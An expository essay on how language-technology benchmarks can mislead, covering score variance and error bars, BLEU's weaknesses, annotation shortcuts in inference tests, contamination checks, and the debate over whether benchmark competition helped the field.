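Large language models add another source of chance, because they normally choose their words partly at random. The same model can get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the luck of which questions are in the test:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Asking every question many times and averaging the results removes most of the prediction variance but doesn't reduce the data variance. Error bars based only on reruns are therefore too narrow for a claim about the model's ability beyond those questions.

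Wang calculates how large the gap between two models' scores must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half of them, the gap must be at least 11 points when only the overall scores from one run are compared. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

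Some influential tests have been much smaller than HumanEval. A popular one, taken from the American school mathematics competition AIME, had 30 questions, so one extra right answer was worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models on the 2024 questions with 20 different seeds each, and found that a single model's score could vary by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, could also move a score by up to 15 points, and running one model on different hardware moved its score by up to 8. The papers that introduced such models had compared their results with one another even though they used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from one to 64 attempts at each question.

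Several of those papers had taken a small DeepSeek model and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The improvements they reported all fell within the range of scores that the original model produced without the extra training. The training could still have helped, because averaging many runs can reveal a gain much smaller than the spread of single runs. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under uniform conditions with repeated runs, they found few significant gains from reinforcement learning on top of DeepSeek's models. Training on worked solutions gave steadier improvements. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that on the 30 AIME questions of 2025, variation between runs makes comparisons of accuracy "questionable", and that even two sets of five runs may disagree.

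The standard formula for error bars can also make them too small. It assumes that questions are independent, but reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. One such test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 for an Anthropic model on DROP with the usual formula, and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. The tagging comparisons above have the same problem, because they treated every word as independent although words are grouped in sentences and articles.

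The formula has another problem on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 84 to 100 percent. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time, a mild fault that is much less serious than leaving out the error bar.

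Other choices also affect a score, including the wording of the instructions and, where another model judges the answers, the choice of judge. Messing (2026) measured these effects in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In a test of whether models' answers were safe, three AI judges rated 141 answers. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 17 percent. The wording of the instructions hardly mattered. On this task and one other, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70 percent too small. Adding test items narrows the error bar but doesn't remove the bias introduced by a lenient judge.

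Before calculating error bars, researchers have to decide whether they want to measure accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark or on the wider range of questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction and shows that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Someone buying a model to answer new questions needs the second. The necessary statistics are old and the software is free, but most papers still report scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces one such program.

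### What BLEU counts

A gain that isn't luck may still come from a poor metric. For twenty years, most translation researchers relied on BLEU, the word-matching metric that Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It works out what share of the machine's single words also appear in a human translation, called the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference:

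BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and so on. For a translation of c words and a longer reference of r words, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c). Scores usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, but a single sentence can show a weakness.

Suppose the reference is "The minister did not approve the new budget for schools", and two systems produce these translations:

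| | "The minister did approve the new budget for schools" | "The minister rejected the new budget for schools" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 9 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Two-word runs | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Three-word runs | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| Four-word runs | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Penalty for length | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| BLEU | 67 | 46 |

The translation that reverses the meaning scores 21 points higher. Leaving out "not" lowers its score only a little because it is a single word, while "rejected" in the other translation matches nothing in the reference and breaks up several runs of matching words. A second reference containing "rejected" would raise the other translation's score, but many test sets have only one reference for each sentence.

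*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn, 2006) describes real cases in which BLEU and human judges ranked translation systems differently. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked first an entry that BLEU ranked sixth, though people had helped to edit that entry's output. The paper also found a similar mismatch between fully automatic systems. Human judges preferred Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, to systems that had learned from translated text, but BLEU ranked it below them. The systems that learned from examples had picked up the phrasing of texts like the references, so their output shared more word sequences with the references.

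Despite these cases, BLEU scores still have some use. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought them suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems that work in similar ways, but objected to using them to rank systems of different kinds.

Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino checked 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021). Nearly 99 percent reported BLEU, and about three quarters used no other automatic metric, although researchers proposed at least 108 metrics in those years that they said were better. A growing share of papers claimed progress from a difference in BLEU alone, without a significance test or human evaluation.

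Many authors had also copied their rivals' scores from earlier papers, which is unreliable even when the test set is the same. BLEU depends on details such as how a program separates punctuation from words, and Matt Post showed in 2018 that common choices could shift a score by as much as 1.8 points. By comparison, Card and colleagues estimated that a typical test of 2,000 sentences has about a 75 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. A paper that used a copied score could report a 1-point gain that came entirely from separating punctuation differently.

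Computational linguists often worry about metrics like BLEU when they write about their field's methods. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed four decades of this writing in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*. Of the 192 papers they took from the ACL's archive, 90 were about metrics, nearly twice as many as were about test data.

### Metrics that learn from human judges

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular competition for metrics. Its organisers collect translations from many systems, have people assess them, and check which metrics agree best with those assessments. In recent years the assessors have often been professional translators who mark each error and how serious it is. Metrics that count matching words, such as BLEU, have done poorly against learned ones such as COMET, a neural network that reads the original sentence, the translation and the reference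 and predicts the rating a person would give. *Stop Using BLEU*, the organisers' 2022 report, found that learned metrics agreed better with people, both on news and on several other kinds of text.

The 2025 competition also included large language models as judges. They were good at ranking whole systems, but established metrics that use a reference did better on individual passages. This matters when replacing BLEU with a language model, because a metric can rank systems correctly and still be a poor guide to whether a given sentence is wrong.

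Learned metrics have faults too. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich found in 2022 that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, which might matter more to a reader than anything else in the sentence. They had a translation system produce many candidates and kept the ones COMET favoured. Developers can use the same method to improve a system, but its COMET score will then rise whether or not readers like the results. To check such a system, they need human judges or at least a metric they didn't use to build it.

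BLEU is still reasonable to use. Developers can run it after every small change, which they could not do with human judges. It gives the same result every time and needs no training data beyond the references, whereas a learned metric may have been trained on few or no human ratings for a language such as Quechua. Human judgements are not automatically better evidence, either. Card and colleagues examined papers from a 2019 conference in which people had rated texts, and found that the most common design used three raters and 100 items. They estimated that a study of this size will usually miss all but large differences. For daily decisions, an automatic metric that is slightly wrong but stable can be more useful than a small panel of raters.

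BLEU is useful during development. If a developer changes one part of a system and BLEU falls by 5 points, something has probably broken. But BLEU is least dependable for comparing systems built in different ways, so it isn't enough to support a published claim that one translates better than the other. Many teams can afford a proper human evaluation for such a claim, since they only need to do it once.

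A significance test would not support such a claim either. Messing points out that these error bars concern reliability, and that checking whether a judge is correct requires outside evidence. The same is true of BLEU. Given several thousand sentences like the one about the minister, a test would find the first system's lead significant, with a very small p-value, even though its output would still wrongly say that the minister had approved the budget.

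## How can a system score well without the ability being tested?

BLEU can give a bad translation a high score because its scoring rule is crude, but a benchmark can mislead even when every item has one right answer and the metric counts correct answers. The system may be using a shortcut, a pattern in the test data that lets it answer correctly without the ability being tested. Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

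Each item in a natural language inference test has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The system takes the premise as true and labels the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it can't be, and neutral if it might be. The best-known collections are SNLI and MNLI. SNLI, from 2015, uses photograph captions as premises. MNLI, which is part of the GLUE suite, draws on sources including fiction, letters and telephone calls. The three labels are about equally common, so a system that always gives the most common one scores about 35 percent.

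### Clues in the hypotheses

To build these collections, researchers showed crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For it, the collection has these hypotheses:

- Entailment: at least three people are on the dock.
- Neutral: the woman is selling the sticks to help her family financially.
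- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

All three are correct, but they follow habits that Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found throughout the collection in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). A worker can quickly write an entailment by making a detail vaguer (for example, "at least three people"), a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, and a contradiction by adding "not". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample item turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of entailment. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts.

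Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the label using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did much the same with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Without clues in the hypotheses, neither classifier could have done better than always guessing the most common label.

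| Test | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested their hypothesis-only classifier on ten collections, and on six it did better than always giving the most common label. In one of the six, a program had generated the hypotheses from an older data set, producing sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The classifier scored 86.6 percent there, while the best published system, which saw both sentences, had scored 80.6 percent. On the other four collections, the classifier learned only to give the most common label.

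These results show that many items can be solved without the premise, but not that other systems solve them that way. To find out more, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. DIIN, a leading system of the time, scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5 percent, about 63 points of which came from the easy items, made it look better at inference than it was. The easy items may also have been easier in other ways. DIIN was evidently using the premise as well, since its score on the hard items was still about twice what guessing would achieve.

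Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels. Some easy items also test real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. In some MNLI training items, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such items labeled entailment and 261 labeled otherwise. A system that always assumed entailment for these items would be right on 89 percent of them.

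McCoy and colleagues suspected that systems had learned this rule of thumb, or heuristic, and two narrower versions of it. They wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of the pairs the heuristics give the right answer, and in the other half they give the wrong one. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50 percent. BERT, which had scored 84 percent on MNLI, got these results:

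| Heuristic: assume entailment if the hypothesis is | A pair where this fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

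BERT's score of 4 percent means that it gave the same wrong answer almost every time, as a system using the heuristic would. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got none right.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. Earlier work suggested that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI had done little to make it use that distinction. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8 percent of MNLI's size, BERT scored almost 100 percent on HANS. But it could do so partly by learning the templates. In another experiment, they left passive sentences that entail the hypothesis out of the added pairs but kept those that don't. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that does entail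 the hypothesis. A high score on HANS is therefore much weaker evidence of the ability being tested if the developers have trained the system on similar pairs.

### Changing one thing at a time

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which someone who knows a benchmark well makes small edits to existing items that usually change the right answer. For example, if the woman on the loading dock is talking to one man instead of two, it no longer follows that at least three people are there. The hypothesis is the same in both versions, so a classifier that ignores the premise will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. A contrast set can show whether a system responds to the detail that decides the answer. Contrast sets tend to be small because the edits take skilled work.

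CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same year, borrows from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. The developer lists the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, and writes simple tests for each one. Some tests have a known answer, so the system should label "I didn't enjoy the flight" as negative. Others change a detail that should not affect the result, such as replacing Chicago with Dallas in a review. A third kind makes a change that should affect the result in a known direction, so adding "The food was awful" should not make the system rate a review more favourably. Failures show the developer what to fix, but the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check.

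Linguists who study grammar use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, with only one of them acceptable. BLiMP, a large English collection from 2020, has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 kinds of contrast. In one pair, the choice is between "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so researchers can calculate the probability it gives to a whole sentence:

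P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

In a minimal-pair test, a model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence than to the unacceptable one. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so length and topic can't explain much of the difference in probability.

A model's score depends on how researchers get the answer out of it. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 4 that had been trained to follow instructions. It gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one in only 58.9 percent of pairs. When they asked it whether each sentence was grammatical and compared the probabilities of "Yes", it scored 88.3 percent. A low score on sentence probabilities is therefore poor evidence that such a model doesn't know the grammar.

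*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of such research, warns that an average over many contrasts can also hide weaknesses. Words like "any" and "ever" usually need a negative or a question nearby, and *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests such words in many languages. Six models averaged 87.9 percent on its Dutch pairs and 96.3 percent on an existing set of Dutch pairs about agreement.

### What newer models score

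In another response to shortcuts, Yixin Nie and colleagues asked people to write hypotheses that would fool a strong model, in three rounds. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced the resulting test, ANLI, and reports that the last two rounds were hard even for a system trained on ANLI, which scored about 43 percent with both sentences and about 42 percent with the hypothesis alone.

Newer models do much better. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models without extra training on the task. The best scores were 89 percent on MNLI, 91 percent on RTE (a smaller inference test in GLUE) and 78 percent on ANLI. Some of the eight were well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures aren't an upper limit.

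Models may have little left to gain on MNLI. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) looked at 40 supposed errors on MNLI by Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, and found that all 40 items were open to interpretation. On one item, 31 of 100 human annotators chose the model's answer. The larger Llama models also did better on HANS than the smaller ones, and the best HANS scores were well above those on ANLI, where no model passed 70 percent.

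BERT trained only on MNLI still fails when lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that it scores 84.6 percent on MNLI and 9.5 percent on the HANS pairs of this kind. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54 percent, although results varied widely between training runs. Overlap may also help some newer models. According to *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models mostly did better on inference items containing metaphors when the two sentences shared more words, but the items with less overlap also tended to be longer, which could have made them harder.

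### Has the model seen the test?

Language models train on enormous amounts of web text, which may include the test items or their answers. This is called contamination, and it lets a model answer from memory. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes continually renewing the test as one remedy. LiveBench, for example, draws its questions from recent sources.

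If researchers have the training data, they can search it for test items. Madaan and colleagues trained two models themselves, looked for eight-token sequences that the test items shared with the training data, and compared scores with and without the overlapping items. They found virtually no score inflation on the inference tests. Much of the overlap probably came from premises, which the test makers had taken from public texts. Seeing a premise in training doesn't give a model the label for a hypothesis that someone wrote later.

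Talman and Chatzikyriakidis set memory and shortcuts against each other by deleting all the nouns from test items. The contradiction about the bamboo sticks would become "A is not taking for any of her", which tells a reader very little but still contains "not". They then calculated how much of a system's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on full items − chance)

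RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had been trained on MNLI. It kept 72 percent of its advantage, so its accuracy fell from 88 percent to only about 73. The seven language models that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 70 percent of theirs on MNLI but 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasoned before answering and kept similar shares on both, though it was tested on a smaller sample.

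If the models were remembering MNLI, deleting words should have hurt them less on items whose text appears in training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no such pattern when they searched a public collection of training text. They also made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known clues. With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the others (37 to 57 percent). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models they tested kept more of their advantage on the items that avoided the clues.

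Replacing a test's items with new ones protects it against memorised answers, but not against shortcuts if the new items are written the same way as the old ones. In the experiment, all eight models scored 93 to 98 percent on complete items without the clues, so they could evidently make these inferences. A high score on MNLI alone wouldn't have shown this, because a model could have earned many of the same points by using the clues.

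Two other language models wrote most of the new items, usually only one volunteer checked each one, and the hypotheses without clues were longer. The companies behind the commercial models don't publish their training data, so those models may still have memorised parts of MNLI. Contamination could also matter more for tests whose questions and answers appear together online.

A model can also score well because it already knows the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test in which each question comes with passages of evidence. With the evidence removed, the models kept 64 to 89 percent of their advantage over guessing. They probably knew the biology, which is useful, but a score on these questions is a poor measure of how well a model reads evidence.

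### When a reworded question is a worse question

Someone who understands a question should still be able to answer it when it is reworded. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword three benchmarks, then tested 23 models on the reworded versions. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points. Changing the grammar, for instance from active to passive, lowered it by only 1.6 points. Kostić and colleagues concluded that language models rely more on surface wording than on abstract knowledge of language.

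Kostić and colleagues give a sample question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The rewriting model changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed one wrong answer from "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation", although its instructions were to keep technical terms. A psychology student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new version. Kostić and colleagues don't report having people check the new questions, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7 points comes from questions that the rewriting damaged.

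They also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU, and called them less robust. But the smallest models had few points to lose. One scored 25.7 percent on the original questions, about what guessing achieves with four options. Applying Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's formula to these scores shows that GPT-OSS-120b kept about 84 percent of its advantage over guessing and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B kept 79 percent, so the larger model was slightly steadier. The ranking of the 23 models on MMLU hardly changed, and rankings often stay similar on newly collected test sets too.

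The answer format can affect a model's score. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that changes to a prompt affected accuracy when models had to answer with a single token, but that the effects were smaller and mostly not significant when models could answer freely. Altered questions can also push a model towards one default answer. When nouns were removed from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87 percent of the items. Measured by raw accuracy, the model kept 22 percent of its advantage over guessing. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its bias towards that label, the figure was 49 percent.

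The best way to check whether a variant is fair is to give it to people. White and Arase did this after rebuilding BLiMP with rarer words, in pairs such as "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". Three native speakers judged a sample that included eight kinds of contrast on which the models had got worse. When they made a choice, they were right 97.7 percent of the time with common words and 87.7 percent with the rarest. They couldn't decide on 15.6 percent of pairs with common words and 32.5 percent with the rarest. The models' accuracy on the same contrasts fell by 6.7 points, but by only 4.2 points on pairs where at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence. More than a third of the drop therefore came from doubtful items. The rest suggests that the models have learned less about the grammar of rare verbs, though the sample was small.

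People take shortcuts too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some said that Jerry had played the violin. On HANS, crowd workers scored only 76 percent, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions. Three linguists scored 97 percent. A poor score on HANS is therefore not enough to show that a system reads differently from people. The pattern of errors is better evidence. Crowd workers were about equally accurate on pairs where the hypothesis followed (75 percent) and pairs where it didn't (77 percent), whereas BERT was almost always right on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second.

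## Has competition on benchmarks served the field despite its faults?

Critics found many of the faults described so far because the tests were public, so much of the case against benchmarks depends on checks that benchmarks made possible. Dickinson and Meurers could search the Penn Treebank for contradictory tags, and Gururangan and colleagues could train a classifier on one half of each SNLI item. The audience at the 1954 translation demonstration could not run checks like these.

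### How unpopular methods won

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA judged research before it had shared tests. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them, so the managers had to go by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Researchers also benefited from having studied under one of a few famous people.

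In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed awarding it through a contest. Entrants would transcribe recordings their systems had never processed. The most accurate system would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University sent a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN sent a hidden Markov model, which learns from examples which words most probably produced a given stretch of sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won by a margin so small that it could have been luck. DARPA therefore invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical model decisively beat the rule-based approach.

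The metric was crude because it counted correct words without considering which ones mattered to the sentence. But it settled a question that the two schools had argued about for years, and having a famous supervisor did not improve a researcher's score.

Something similar happened in 2012 at the ImageNet contest, in which systems label photographs. Neural networks were out of favour because they were slow and awkward to train, but one called AlexNet beat every other kind of system by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly the same as one from 1989, but its makers had trained it on graphics cards, which let them use 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions. He thinks the field might have taken many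 more years to accept deep learning without a striking result on a test that everybody understood.

In both cases the score changed what experts believed, which is stronger evidence that benchmarks helped than the fact that the field advanced while using them.

### Do shared tests wear out?

Statisticians have long had reason to distrust such contests. Suppose 100 teams each build a system whose true accuracy is 80 percent, and all are tested on the same 500 film reviews. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points, so if chance affects each score independently, the best of the 100 will score about 84.5 percent. Other teams copy the winner, try variations and keep whichever scores highest. Through this process, called adaptive overfitting, the record can keep rising while true accuracy stays at 80 percent, and testing on 500 new reviews would show that the whole gain was luck. The textbook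 precaution, which builders of taggers had long ignored, is to set the test data aside and use it only once.

Researchers can check whether this has happened by making a second test by the same procedure and running the old systems on it. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Each SQuAD item has a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer is a stretch of words in the passage. Answers are scored by F1 over words. If the gold answer is "11" and a system answers "11 kids", precision is one half, recall is 1 and F1 is 67 percent. Research groups had competed on SQuAD for almost four years, and by 2020 the best systems scored more than 40 points above the baseline that SQuAD's makers had published in 2016.

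To match the original, Miller and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, in the versions online around June 2016. They hired crowd workers through the same website, with the same instructions and the same hourly pay, adjusted for inflation. This produced 7,938 new questions. Teams had entered SQuAD by uploading their programs to a server, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of the original entries exactly as submitted. They then built three more tests in the same way from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods. Members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each test, after practising on 500 others.

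| F1 score | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems' scores differed from their old ones by 1.5 points on average. Scores on the new test did not level off as scores on the old one rose, as they should have if teams had been fitting their systems to chance features of the old test. The latest entries should also have lost the most in that case. Systems at the top of the table did lose somewhat more, with XLNet dropping 2.7 points and the much older AllenNLP BiDAF 0.7, but people also lost 2.7 points. The new questions were probably a little harder, or their gold answers a little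 noisier.

SQuAD's test answers were secret, which may have protected it, but its development set was public, answers included, and teams used it constantly to choose between versions of their systems. Scores on the two sets still matched closely, except for three systems that had been trained on the development set. Earlier replications had found little or no adaptive overfitting in well-known image tests or in a large group of Kaggle contests, the "game" that Manning had complained of. One likely reason is that real systems get many of the same items wrong, so luck plays a smaller part in which of 100 systems scores best than it would if their errors were independent.

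This is good evidence against one fear, but it doesn't show whether models rely on shortcuts, which would still work on new questions written in the same way, or whether they were trained on copies of the test from the web.

### Rankings and scores

The models' average score fell on the other three tests, by 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. People's scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. A developer who chose XLNet to answer questions about product reviews because its score of 95.1 was level with people's would have got a system more than ten points worse than people.

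Even so, the ranking of the systems mostly held. Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line to each comparison, and each extra point on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.36 extra points on the Amazon test. A 10-point lead on SQuAD therefore typically became a lead of nearly 14 points on Amazon. When scores on two tests follow a rising line, they can differ greatly between the tests while the ranking changes little.

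The ranking was less stable among systems with similar scores. XLNet led XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on SQuAD but trailed it by 4.0 on Amazon, where XLNet dropped from first place to fifth. Jenga fell from 62nd to 71st even on the matched Wikipedia questions. XLNet also lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times*, where BERT-Large lost about 2, and nobody could explain why. A benchmark like SQuAD can reliably separate good systems from mediocre ones, but Manning's couple of percent is too small a difference to predict with any confidence which system will do better on other text.

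The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases a general defence of benchmarks on this contrast. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he lists the usual complaints (narrow goals, gaming, data artefacts, poor transfer to the real world) and accepts all of them. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statisticians' advice and the method worked anyway. He argues that it worked because the lasting product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, which carries over to other data sets even though the accuracy figures don't.

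His most striking evidence comes from *ImageNot* (2024), a study that tests this claim on a set of images as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, full of noisy material from the web. The researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much. The paper warns against treating this as proof that scores measure capabilities. Results on practical tasks have also been less favorable. Later advances on ImageNet brought little or no improvement on four of six real-world image collections, which ranged from diseased leaves to animals caught by camera traps.

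All the designs in the ImageNot experiment were trained on the same data, whereas language models are not, and Hardt thinks this threatens their rankings. A model trained on many school mathematics problems will do well on a test of school mathematics, but may be no better at learning than a rival trained on few. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination. Nobody has leaked a test item or broken a rule, but the comparison is still unfair, as it would be between two students if only one knew what kind of exam to expect.

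The proposed remedy is to prepare everyone. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, took 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the models pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

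Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76 percent of the time before the training and 88 percent afterwards. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect for two mathematics tests, using a method that needs no training data.

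Unlike the usual rankings, though, these compare what models could do after equal preparation, which matters to someone choosing a model to train further. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs with the preparation it already has.

Hardt sees another difficulty in leaderboards that combine many tasks. If model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third, a leaderboard that ranks by average place puts A first, with 1.33 to B's 1.67. Suppose two weak models then join, and they come last on the first two tests but place between B and A on the third. A's average place worsens to 2.00 and B takes the lead, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of places would avoid this reversal, but then somebody has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. Hardt concludes that the old stability of rankings doesn't extend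 to such leaderboards, so his defence is strongest for single-task benchmarks, which the field has been moving away from.

### The cost in variety

Koch and Peterson accept most of the case for benchmarks, but argue that the arrangement that made the field so productive also narrowed it into a "monoculture". They interviewed 45 people, searched archives, and counted papers on five approaches to machine learning among 90,000 from leading conferences, including the ACL's, between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

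Their explanation is that when a contribution counts because it beats the best score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best system. Researchers then overlook other merits. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which shows how well a method learns from a little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced it. That is a loss for anyone who wants to know how people learn language, as Manning did, because people need far fewer examples than these networks do.

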